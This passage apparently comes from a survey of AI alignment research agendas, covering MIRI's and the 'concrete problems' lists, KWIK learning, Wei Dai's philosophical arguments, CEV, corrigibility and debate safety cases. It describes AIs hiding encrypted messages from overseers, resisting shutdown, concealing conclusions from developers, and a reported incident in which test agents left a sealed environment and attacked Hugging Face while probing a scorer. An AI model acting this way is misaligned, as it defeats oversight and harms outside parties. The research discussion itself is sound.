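The five problems also affect one another. When oversight takes a lot of effort, designers use easier substitutes, such as checking whether the floor looks clean. These substitutes miss more side effects and have more loopholes, so a failure to solve the oversight problem makes two of the others worse.

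*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the definitions with real cases to look for what the definitions miss. One gap is in the definition of an accident, which starts from what the designer intended, so it doesn't cover a system that does exactly what its designer wanted but harms somebody else.

### MIRI's eight problems

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. By 2016 MIRI had written a list of research problems for people who used them, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked what could go wrong if future AI resembled the machine learning of the time but was far more capable. The last column of the table gives the most similar problem on the other 2016 list.

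| MIRI's topic | Question | Nearest concrete problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Can a system notice that its training data don't settle a case? | Distribution shift |
| Robust human imitation | Can it reliably do what a trusted person would have done? | None |
| Informed oversight | Can it help an overseer to judge its work? | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Can its goal be about the world, not its sensors? | Reward hacking |
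| Conservative concepts | Can it avoid strange examples that technically qualify? | None |
| Impact measures | Can it avoid unnecessary effects? | Side effects |
| Mild optimization | Can it stop when the result is good enough? | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Can it lack the usual reasons to deceive people or seize resources? | None |

The overlap is partly due to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the concrete list and inspired some of MIRI's topics in conversation. But Taylor and colleagues had different standards, wanting guarantees such as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period and, like Yudkowsky in 2001, rejecting safeguards that depend on the AI's ignorance.

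Informed oversight shows how the two lists differ. Amodei and colleagues worried that a person has too little time to check everything. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a person with plenty of time may still fail, even when the AI is less intelligent than the person. For example, an AI that writes novels could copy an obscure book and change the wording, and finding the original is much harder than copying it. In a more extreme case, an AI hides encrypted messages in the random-looking details of its cat pictures, and no overseer without the key can tell them from ordinary ones.

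Mild optimization addresses a different concern, which Jessica Taylor illustrated in a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A robot that just walks over and makes a sandwich might succeed 99.9% of the time. If it first made sure that nobody could switch it off, its success rate might rise to 99.9999%. A system that always chooses the plan most likely to succeed would therefore interfere with people.

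### A predictor that can say "don't know"

For inductive ambiguity, Taylor and colleagues could build on an existing method. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied learning programs that may answer "don't know" but may never give a wrong answer. Each time the program answers "don't know", somebody tells it the right answer. The aim is to limit how often this happens, whatever examples turn up and in whatever order. The guarantee therefore holds even when new cases don't resemble the old ones. Yudkowsky had found that ordinary statistical testing lacked such a guarantee.

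In the simplest method, the program keeps a list of hypotheses. If they all agree about a new example, the program gives their answer. If they disagree, it outputs "don't know", learns the answer, and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong.

Taylor and colleagues used an old story about a neural network that was supposed to recognise Soviet tanks but learned to recognise sunny days. If all the Soviet tanks in the training photographs face left on snow in sunshine, and all the American ones face right on bare ground under cloud, four hypotheses fit the photographs. The label could depend on the tank's shape, the weather, the ground or the direction the tank faces, and the correct hypothesis is shape.

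| New photograph | Shape | Weather | Ground | Direction | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, sun, bare ground, facing right | American | Soviet | American | American | Don't know |
| American, cloud, snow, facing right | American | – | Soviet | American | Don't know |
| Soviet, cloud, bare ground, facing right | Soviet | – | – | American | Don't know |
| Soviet, cloud, snow, facing right | Soviet | – | – | – | Soviet |

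Each "don't know" removes at least one wrong hypothesis and never the right one. The program can therefore give that answer at most three times with four hypotheses, and at most *n* − 1 times with *n*. It may need fewer. A photograph of an American tank in sunshine, on snow and facing left would have removed all three wrong hypotheses at once.

A narrow list of hypotheses makes learning much faster. Li and colleagues imagine a bar in which one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so a program predicting fights outputs "don't know" at most 379 times. Without any assumption about the cause, the program might have to observe each of about a million possible groups.

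With 100 hypotheses and two possible labels, a program that is never allowed a mistake may have to say "don't know" 99 times. If it is allowed one mistake, it has to say so at most 12 times, because it can predict the label that most hypotheses give when few enough disagree, and say "don't know" only when the split is more even. Allowing one mistake would be worthwhile for many uses, but not where that mistake might be a catastrophe.

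Noise also makes the program say "don't know" more often. Suppose it has to estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, and sees one toss each time it says "don't know". Li and colleagues show that (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses are enough to estimate the probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure. About 38,000 tosses are enough to get within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence.

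### When the truth is not on the list

The guarantee assumes that one of the hypotheses is correct, an assumption called realizability. Suppose the army really wants to identify hostile tanks, and the correct rule, which is not among the hypotheses, depends on a tank's markings rather than its shape. In training and in the first three photographs, shape and markings always agree, so the program is left with only the shape hypothesis. Then the army captures a Soviet tank and paints its own markings on it. The program labels the tank hostile instead of answering "don't know", because no other hypothesis remains that could give a different answer.

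With only two labels, the program can never detect that the right hypothesis is missing from its list. It requests a label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them survives whichever label it receives. When they all agree, it doesn't request the label, so it isn't corrected if it is wrong. With three or more labels, the list can run out, which reveals the problem. Li and colleagues' definition limits how often a program can say "don't know", even when the right hypothesis is missing. Once the program reaches that limit, it must answer every time, though its answers may be wrong.

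People could check a random sample of the confident answers. This would catch frequent mistakes, but it relies again on ordinary statistical testing, which assumes that future cases will resemble current ones.

Taylor and colleagues knew about these limits. An extension of the method handles some cases in which no hypothesis is exactly right, but even for simple linear rules, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Without the extension, efficient versions existed only for small finite sets of hypotheses and a few other simple kinds of rule, all far simpler than the neural networks the list was written for.

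Taylor tried a weaker assumption. Let P be the true probabilities of the possible rules and Q the program's own. She required that, for some number *k*, every rule *f* satisfies

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

She called this a "grain of truth", because the program may be wrong about every rule as long as it never gives any rule less than 1/*k* of its true probability. So an event's true probability is at most *k* times the program's estimate. If *k* is 1,000 and the program estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a million, the true chance is at most one in 1,000. Early results suggested that a program could do fairly well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings. But the program still has to give some weight to everything that might be true, much as Russell's answer about assistance games required a broad enough range of possible goals.

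### How the project ended

MIRI planned for several researchers to work on the eight topics, with Taylor in charge. Taylor came to think that her work on inductive ambiguity was probably a dead end, although she wasn't very confident. On the other topics, she and her colleagues understood the problems a little better but had no concrete results. She spent most of her time on other things, including logical induction.

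Taylor mainly blamed the difficulty of the problems and the way MIRI had chosen them. MIRI listed a topic if it seemed important and a solution seemed plausible, usually because an existing method had an obvious flaw and humans somehow did better. For logical uncertainty, by contrast, researchers felt strongly that a solution must exist, and they could recognise one when they saw it. It wasn't clear that the problem of environmental goals had a recognisable mathematical statement.

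She also thought that some essential problems were philosophically hard, and that putting current ideas about them into mathematical form would fail because the ideas were confused. Every agenda she knew of, including the concrete list, either contained problems that seemed impossible or ignored large parts of alignment. She still recommended MIRI's paper to newcomers as a way of learning to think about the subject.

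This is an unusually frank report on a failed attempt to split up the problem, from the person best placed to give it. It is weaker evidence about the research problems themselves, because a few people worked on them part-time for about a year, and Taylor said she strongly preferred theory to experiment. Someone content to run an experiment and improve on the result might have made more progress, as people did on the other list.

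### The five problems ten years later

Researchers have made the most visible progress on scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training an agent to play Atari games from only a few rewards, with a learned model to fill in the rest. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and others did something very close to that, using people's comparisons between pairs of clips of the agent's behavior. The approach saves a great deal of human time, but it doesn't help with MIRI's version of the problem, in which people can't judge the work.

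Researchers have studied distribution shift extensively, but their methods help least when an AI's own search produces the unfamiliar cases, as happens with reward models. Work on side effects still lacks a generally accepted measure of impact. Safe exploration has partly become a question of containment, because a developer can let an agent try almost anything inside a sealed test environment, as long as the agent can't affect anything outside it.

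Reward hacking now occurs outside toy examples. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reported cheating by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warned that its estimates that month of how long a task the model could complete were not robust. Cheating makes any such estimate hard to interpret, because counting a task as solved when the model cheated overstates its ability, while counting it as failed may understate what the model could have done honestly.

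A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated separately and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to understand how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

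The incident fits several entries on the 2016 list. The agents' focus on the scorer resembles reward hacking, and the harm to an outside company was a side effect of a test about something else. Oversight failed too, since OpenAI took a week after the attack to trace it to its own agents. The test also relied on an environment that was supposed to be sealed but wasn't. The list's terms describe the incident well, but it is hard to say which of the five problems somebody should have solved to prevent it.

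In 2013, Steinhardt and Amodei had found it implausible that a capable AI would pursue the measure of success instead of success itself. The agents in July were capable enough to break into a company, and METR's account suggests that they were after a scoring program. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that an AI can work well without being safe. But he had not expected a series of smaller accidents that people could learn from, and by 2026 one had at least begun. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, so the warning had some effect, though a pause does not solve any of the five problems.

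### What a later list adds

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of an international conference, divides research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling them after deployment. Nearly all of the 2016 list would fall under development. Assessment hardly appears there as a separate subject, because few systems in 2016 were capable enough to need elaborate testing. Control was one of the four areas that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark named in 2015, but the 2016 list has no entry for stopping or correcting a system already in use.

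The newer list also combines the parts differently. It recommends "defence in depth", an approach from safety engineering in which several protections back each other up. The four tests check whether the solutions to the parts add up to a safe system. With defence in depth, each part can be imperfect as long as another part catches what it misses.

How much it helps to combine protections depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three of them each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same 10%, the second and third add nothing. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar point about combining several rewards, since one kind of bad behaviour might score well on all of them. Failures are less likely to be independent when an AI can search for actions that every protection misses.

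## The view that the core of the problem is philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has argued since the field's early days that a good future with AI depends on philosophical questions nobody knows how to answer. If he is right, researchers could solve every problem on the 2016 lists and still get a far worse future than was possible. Using several protections together can guard against an AI that misbehaves, but it doesn't help if their designers are wrong about what a good outcome would be.

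### Dai's argument

The case that Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, put forward comes down to four premises:

1. A good long-term future requires the right answers to many philosophical questions.
2. People find these questions hard to answer.
3. Researchers know of only a few ways to get the answers right while building powerful AI.
4. Human weaknesses, competition and poor coordination make each of these ways likely to fail.

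He concluded that even if everything else about AI goes well, something important will probably go wrong here. At first he could think of only three ways to succeed. Other people later suggested the last two in the table, which made him slightly more optimistic.

| Way to get the answers right | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Solve the important problems first and program in the answers | Philosophers have debated many of them for generations without agreeing |
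| Work out what good philosophical reasoning is and program that in | Hardly anyone is working on it |
| Have an AI learn philosophical reasoning from people or simulated people | It may learn their errors too |
| Halt technology after AI arrives but before people settle space, and think for as long as it takes | Everyone who could break the halt has to keep to it |
| Build AIs that accept correction, and rely on users who care about philosophy | Something may corrupt the users' values first |

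The second way requires metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. Dai wants people to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof line by line even if neither could have found it, but nobody has a comparable procedure for checking an argument about fairness.

One commenter, a physicist, called this an argument from lack of imagination, because there may be ways Dai had not thought of. Dai replied that he had not claimed his list was complete, and that repeated failure to find an easy approach is some evidence that a problem is hard. The physicist accepted this but suggested that alignment might go well enough without anyone settling its foundations, just as quantum electrodynamics makes extremely precise predictions although its mathematics is still not fully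 consistent. The comparison is encouraging, but physicists knew their theory worked because they could measure the results.

Another reader asked how much philosophy a fairly good future requires, rather than the best possible one. Dai conceded a significant chance that it requires little, but he didn't want to rely on luck. He thought the philosophy would probably take people at least a hundred years. His first premise is therefore weaker than it sounds, because part of what he fears is a pleasant future that falls far short of what was possible. That would be a real loss, but not the catastrophe that most of the literature on friendly AI is about.

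Dai accepts that the problem has parts. His own list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019), begins with decision theory and includes open-source game theory, the field FairBot belongs to. It also covers ethics in an infinite universe, the fair distribution of benefits, and how an AI should combine its users' preferences. Some of these have already become mathematical problems, as MIRI's three stages would predict. For most of the others, philosophers don't agree on what would count as a solution.

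A philosopher who had moved into AI safety told Dai that the questions were important but very intractable. Understanding just one of them requires reading at least ten papers closely, and trying to resolve it would probably take a book. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the main questions of ethics in *On What Matters* and convinced few of his colleagues.

### How a philosophical answer changes what an AI should do

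Suppose an AI can bring about one of two futures. In the first, ten people each have a welfare of 10. In the second, a hundred people each have a welfare of 2, where 0 is a life only just worth living. If the best future is the one with the most total welfare, the AI should choose the second, by 200 to 100. If it is the one with the highest average welfare, the AI should choose the first, by 10 to 2. The AI can know every fact about both futures and still not know which to choose.

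The AI could split its confidence between the two theories, but it would have to compare their scores. The total view favours the second future by 100 points, and the average view favours the first by 8. If the AI weights these numbers by its confidence, it picks the second future whenever it gives the total view more than about a 7.4% chance of being right. If it first rescales the two theories so that their gaps are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. The choice of scale is also a philosophical question, and is part of the problem of moral uncertainty on Muehlhauser's 2011 list.

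Questions about welfare get stranger when an AI can create new kinds of mind. A commenter on Dai's post *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) suggested that a mature theory of welfare would favour either a few minds much "larger" than ours or a great many "smaller" ones. It would be a coincidence if the best size were exactly human. The table compares three ways to spend 1,000 units of energy, using invented figures.

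| Minds created | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small ones | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 100 of human size | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 giant one | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The total view favors the small minds and the average view favors the giant one, so neither favors people. This is a reasonable ground for distrusting both theories, but an AI deciding how to use a galaxy would still need some theory, or a rule for deciding without one.

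An AI that schedules meetings needs neither. One of Dai's critics argued that many philosophical problems matter only once AI is enormously capable, so people can leave them to an aligned superintelligence. The critic may be right about population ethics, but decisions about how much say AI systems get, or who may settle space, could come much earlier and be hard to reverse.

### Impossibility theorems and fixed utility functions

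In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2018) used results from population ethics to argue that no formula philosophers could find will satisfy us. Ethicists have proved that certain strong intuitions about populations can't all be true. A simple case, in the tradition of Parfit's work, adds a third future to the two above.

| Future | Who lives in it | Total | Average |
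|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| B | The same 10 at 11, and 90 more at 0.5 | 155 | 1.55 |
| C | The same 100 people as in B, all at 2 | 200 | 2 |

Everyone in A is better off in B, and the extra people in B have lives worth living, so B seems better than A. C has the same people as B but more total welfare, shared equally, so C seems better than B. But many people also feel that ten excellent lives are better than a hundred barely good ones, which makes A better than C. A utility function ranks futures by giving each one a number. If B's number is higher than A's and C's is higher than B's, then C's must be higher than A's, so any utility function must contradict at least one of the three judgements.

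The total view is incompatible with the last judgement, and the average view with the first. Other theories avoid both results but have unwelcome implications of their own, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved versions of the conflict from much weaker assumptions.

Eckersley concluded that an AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He proposed giving it uncertain objectives instead, so that it either leaves some pairs of futures unranked or spreads its confidence over many complete rankings. The theorems then imply a minimum amount of doubt. Every complete ranking of A, B and C breaks at least one of the three judgements, so the chances of breaking each must add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement must have a chance of a third or more of being wrong. With *n* judgements that can't all hold,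 at least one has a chance of 1/*n* or more.

The mathematics is sound, but a fixed utility function is still possible for someone who accepts its unpleasant implications. The total view, for example, gives a consistent one. Uncertainty also protects people only if the AI responds to it in the right way, such as by asking people or keeping both options open when its rankings disagree. If the AI instead averages over its rankings and maximises the result, it has a fixed utility function again. Eckersley only conjectured that uncertain objectives would lead to fewer severe accidents.

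### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a way to build a friendly AI without first answering such questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree. He called these shared wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

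In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. The AI only has to correct this one false belief to see that he would want box B. Other cases require much longer extrapolation, and Yudkowsky named three things to track. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The AI should be more careful when any of them is large. Yudkowsky also intended the process only as a starting point, which the extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

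CEV has an advantage over a hand-written goal. In Muehlhauser and Bostrom's example, ancient Greeks who built machines using CEV need not have made slavery permanent if they would have rejected it on reflection. But CEV doesn't remove the need for philosophy. Suppose 60% of people would end up favouring the total view and 40% the average view. Their wishes conflict, so CEV gives no instruction, but the AI must still either use the galaxy in some way or leave it alone.

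The conclusions people reach may also depend on how they reflect. Someone who hears the best argument for the total view first may settle on it, while her twin, who hears the same arguments in another order, settles on the average view. To choose between the two routes, the designers need a standard for good reflection, which is again a question of metaphilosophy. Dai wants an AI to be able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Extrapolation also has to start from an accurate account of what people want now, which their behaviour alone doesn't determine.

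People might also reflect carefully and still arrive at something terrible. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai suggests that human morality is often the product of status games that amplify random aspects of what people value. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target at all, and mention sociopaths and sadists. CEV would partly deal with such people, because a sadist's wishes would mostly conflict with everyone else's, but it would not correct a mistake that nearly everybody would make.

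### Assistants that leave the questions to people

CEV requires an AI to understand people's idealised wishes before it acts. A more modest plan is to build corrigible assistants, which accept correction and shutdown, and let people do the philosophy at their own pace. In 2019 Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, initially thought this approach would "just work" if enough of the people in charge cared about getting the answers right.

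Dai objected that the people might not stay reliable. Someone could use AI to change their values deliberately, or an AI could do so by accident. A corrigible AI in a fast-moving world has to ask its overseer many questions, and some of them might distort the overseer's judgement. Competition makes this worse, because a company whose assistant refuses risky requests may lose customers to one whose assistant doesn't. If assistants obey the companies instead of the users, a few people gain enormous power, which can corrupt them too.

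Shah treated deliberate manipulation mainly as a problem of incentives, for policy to deal with. On accidental corruption, he thought overseers who worried about it could tell the AI to be careful, and the AI could hold back dangerous questions until they had a theory of which ones were dangerous. He also asked why the same risks did not already apply to people thinking without AI, since a question that would corrupt an overseer when an AI asks it would presumably also corrupt her when she thinks of it herself.

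They do apply, but at a different speed. A person meets a few disturbing arguments in a year, whereas an AI that looks for effective ones could present her with thousands. Shah's proposal to hold back the questions seems sensible, but it requires the AI to recognise a dangerous question before anyone has the theory. By the end of the exchange, Shah was still optimistic, but he said he had no good arguments for his optimism and took it out of his newsletter. Dai did not object to work on corrigibility, but he wanted to avoid discouraging people from trying anything else.

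In 2025 a commenter returned to the question of who does the correcting, pointing out that the public could press for a corrigible AI's good philosophical conclusions to be replaced with bad ones. To prevent this, the commenter proposed a worldwide search for philosophical talent. The winners would work in isolation from public pressure, perhaps in 20 separate groups, and after 30 years somebody would act on the conclusions of one group chosen at random. The delay and the lottery might keep the philosophers honest. But the search depends on a test of philosophical ability, which the commenter would validate against other people's opinions of philosophers.

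Dai has also come to doubt that one AI can be both fully aligned with people and good at philosophy. Philosophers disagree about what values are, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about them. One serious possibility is that people are wrong about some moral truths, in which case an AI shouldn't always do what people want. An AI that took this seriously might gather resources and keep its options open until it had worked out ethics, as Dai thinks a competent person should. Developers would see that behaviour as dangerous and train against it. The AI might then learn to avoid such reasoning or to hide its conclusions.

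One reply is to use separate systems for philosophy and for action. A system that researches philosophy needn't have goals of its own, and a different system that doesn't do philosophy can carry out instructions. This looks like a good way to avoid the conflict if developers build AI like that, but somebody still has to decide which of the first system's conclusions to give the second.

### Waiting for AI to help

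The philosopher who told Dai that his problems were intractable still thought that future assistants could help by laying out every view on a question, the most serious objections to each, the replies, and the objections to the replies. Human philosophers spend whole careers on a small part of this work and make mistakes that their successors have to find.

Dai answered that the map of arguments grows exponentially. If every argument meets three objections, there are 363 objections after five rounds and 88,572 after ten. No person can read that many, so somebody has to judge which branches matter. Philosophers who have read the same literature already disagree about that. Dai expects people to be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions as well.

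A lot depends on whether AI becomes good at philosophy as fast as it becomes good at everything else. One writer compared the danger to having the technology of 1960 with the philosophy of 1460. Dai gave two reasons to expect such a gap. Engineers can use machine learning aggressively in science because experiments expose its errors, and philosophy has no equivalent. Technical ability is also far more profitable, so developers will work on it first.

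Shah thought the gap might even narrow, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and because there is a lot of philosophical writing to train on. He also expected AIs to develop much as humans did and to end up with a similar range of abilities. Dai accepted that this could happen, but he thought it risky to count on AI acquiring philosophical ability for the same reason humans did, since nobody knows what that reason is. Shah called this a strong argument.

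Direct evidence about how well current models do philosophy is thin, partly because people disagree about how to grade the answers. OpenAI's o1 model, introduced in 2024, did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in open-ended writing. Models have improved a lot since, but the cause of the gap remains, because developers can still check a calculation far more easily than a philosophical argument. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls this difficulty in checking the biggest part of the challenge, but still thinks it reasonably likely that people can get AIs to do good philosophy.

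Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, discussed some possible methods in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation. In one, AIs design the tests that later AIs are trained on. His interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, was sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Another method is to train several AIs with different principles of reasoning and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

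As with combined protections, agreement between such AIs is good evidence only if their errors are independent. If three of them each have a 70% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they have all learned the same mistakes. Different principles of reasoning would help make their errors independent, but their training data would still overlap a great deal.

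Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on alignment, is more concerned with how an AI does philosophy. His essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes the usual method of comparing intuitions about cases with general principles and revising either until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. For instance, someone who likes the total view and discovers that it implies C is better than A must either accept this or change the principle. Two careful people may make different revisions and both end up with consistent views.

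Carlsmith compares this to distribution shift. People formed their values in familiar situations, and philosophy is one way of extending those values to unfamiliar ones. An AI might agree with us about every ordinary case but extend those values differently, and nobody would find out until it faced a case like the galaxy. Developers therefore need a model that revises its views in ways people would endorse, not just one that writes good philosophy papers. This is hard to test when people disagree.

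If AI help arrives too late, the remaining option is to slow down. In a post on *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades, judging by the pace of comparable fields. He also worried that a movement to solve such problems would become attached to its own solutions and stop noticing that it needed a long pause. A critic thought a pause would do perhaps ten times as much good once AI could help with the work. Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since an early pause would make a later one easier.

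### How progress on visible problems could do harm

Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, so he was puzzled to feel bad when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. His explanation became *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025). A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and are therefore unlikely to release an AI before it is solved. One example is an AI that helps people build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure or falls into a common blind spot, so leaders may release an AI without solving it.

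Solving a legible problem removes a reason for developers to wait. Suppose the legible problems will take eight years to solve and the illegible ones twelve, and developers will release a very powerful AI as soon as the legible ones are solved. At release, the illegible problems will still need four more years of work. If extra researchers double the pace of work on the legible problems, the release comes after four years, with eight years of work left on the illegible ones. If they double the pace on the illegible problems, those are solved after six years, two years before the release.

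The conclusion reverses if developers won't wait. Suppose they will release the AI after four years whatever happens. Doubling the work on the legible problems then means those problems are solved at release instead of half solved, which is better. So the argument depends on whether leaders would delay the release.

Several readers of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that legible problems would hold up a release. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to force a release even if everyone could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. But OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack suggests that a visible failure can delay a developer, at least temporarily. Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems would hold up a release.

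It also assumes that the two kinds of work are separate. In discussing training with human feedback, Paul Christiano had argued that researchers sometimes need to solve an easy, visible problem to gain the knowledge and skills for a harder one. Dai asked whether even less visible problems might lie behind the harder one. One commenter worried less about lost time than about damage, because methods that fix a visible problem can make a hidden one worse. The commenter's main example is training with human feedback, and the sycophancy it can produce is consistent with this concern.

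Dai's practical advice is easier to accept than his claim about harm. He thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. But some of the philosophical problems he raises may never become visible to most leaders, and he has admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about this. He thinks it might do more good to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, though leaders can't do much in response to that warning except wait.

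### Whether there is anything to solve

Some people think that "solving alignment" is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. His example was a visitor who tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. These people think good relations between AI and people are more like good government, which a country has to maintain and never solves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that the people affected should negotiate an AI's standards fits this view well.

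The comparison suits the question of how people with different values should live together. One critic of Dai thought that philosophy and politics together could secure perhaps 80% or 90% of what the future could be worth, partly through bargains between people who disagree. Each group might use its share of resources as it likes, though another reader noted that everyone might then be horrified by what somebody else does. But parts of alignment do have solutions. For example, the question of whether an AI resists being switched off has an answer. Politics also can't keep correcting an irreversible decision, such as sending out machines that copy themselves across the galaxy.

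Dai raised a similar doubt about metaphilosophy in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), where he wondered why almost nobody else worked on it. He described four acquaintances in AI safety. One expected to leave the philosophy to human minds copied into computers, and another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy but was too busy to discuss it. The third kept the subject in the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it was important but was better at something else. Dai thought this was far from having the problem under control.

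A reader who was building a company replied that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. The reader also thought people reason badly in long abstract chains and learn more by building things and seeing what fails. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up by running a company. The reader answered that running one had clarified practical decisions and the reader's own values more than reading had. That is believable, but a company gets its feedback from customers and bank accounts, which can't be used to test whether the total view is true.

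Dai accepts that there may be no correct method and wishes more people would study that possibility. The problem would still be urgent even if no correct method existed. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that an AI could perhaps discover a correct answer for us later, but if there is none, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand the decisions to something more intelligent than they are.

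## Working backwards from a safety argument: debate and the UK Alignment Project

Wei Dai expects his philosophical questions to take people at least a hundred years, but AI companies decide every few months whether to deploy a new system. They could use a safety case to justify deploying it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, and several AI companies have promised them, or something similar, for future systems. Researchers can also use a safety case to divide up the alignment problem. They write the argument they would like to make about a future AI, look for the steps they can't yet support, and turn each one into a research problem.

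Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked backwards from a safety argument at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They imagined an AI slightly better than people at AI research, which a company uses for its own work. One copy works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Another copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Buhl and colleagues excluded questions that involve value judgements, which sets aside most of Dai's problems.

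The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, such as faked results. To prevent it, the company trains the AI through debates, in which another AI points out its mistakes to a judge. The argument makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well.
2. An AI that plays the game well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company uses it.
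4. A small number of errors can't cause a disaster.

The table shows what each claim needs, a field that could supply it, and how much Buhl and colleagues had in 2025.

| Claim | What it needs | Field | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof that good debaters can exist with realistic computing power | Computational complexity | A promising new set of rules |
| 1 | Evidence that training finds them | Game theory, learning theory | Results for much simpler games |
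| 1 | Evidence that the AI isn't holding back good moves | Interpretability, learning theory | Early ideas |
| 2 | Proof that a short debate gives nearly the same answer as examining every argument | Computational complexity | The same new rules |
| 2 | Evidence that small errors don't change the answer | Mathematics, experiments | None |
| 2 | Judges who aren't systematically wrong | Cognitive science | A few experiments |
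| 3 | Further training during use | Machine learning | A fairly simple argument |
| 4 | Analysis of the harm the AI could do | Computer security | An outline for one kind of harm |

Buhl and colleagues concluded that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques". They wrote it to find out which techniques were missing.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to argue against each other. Two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

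Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every possible holiday. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of arguments and replies, but a debate follows a single branch. If both debaters are strong, each avoids branches where it would lose, so the result of one branch is evidence about the whole tree.

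A long calculation can shrink in the same way. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes among the numbers from 0 to 15, when there are six. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice divides that half again.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Part Bob disputes |
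|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge now only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each doubling of the range adds one round, so a dispute about a million numbers takes about 20 rounds. The judge adds a few pairs of figures and checks one number, without counting the primes.

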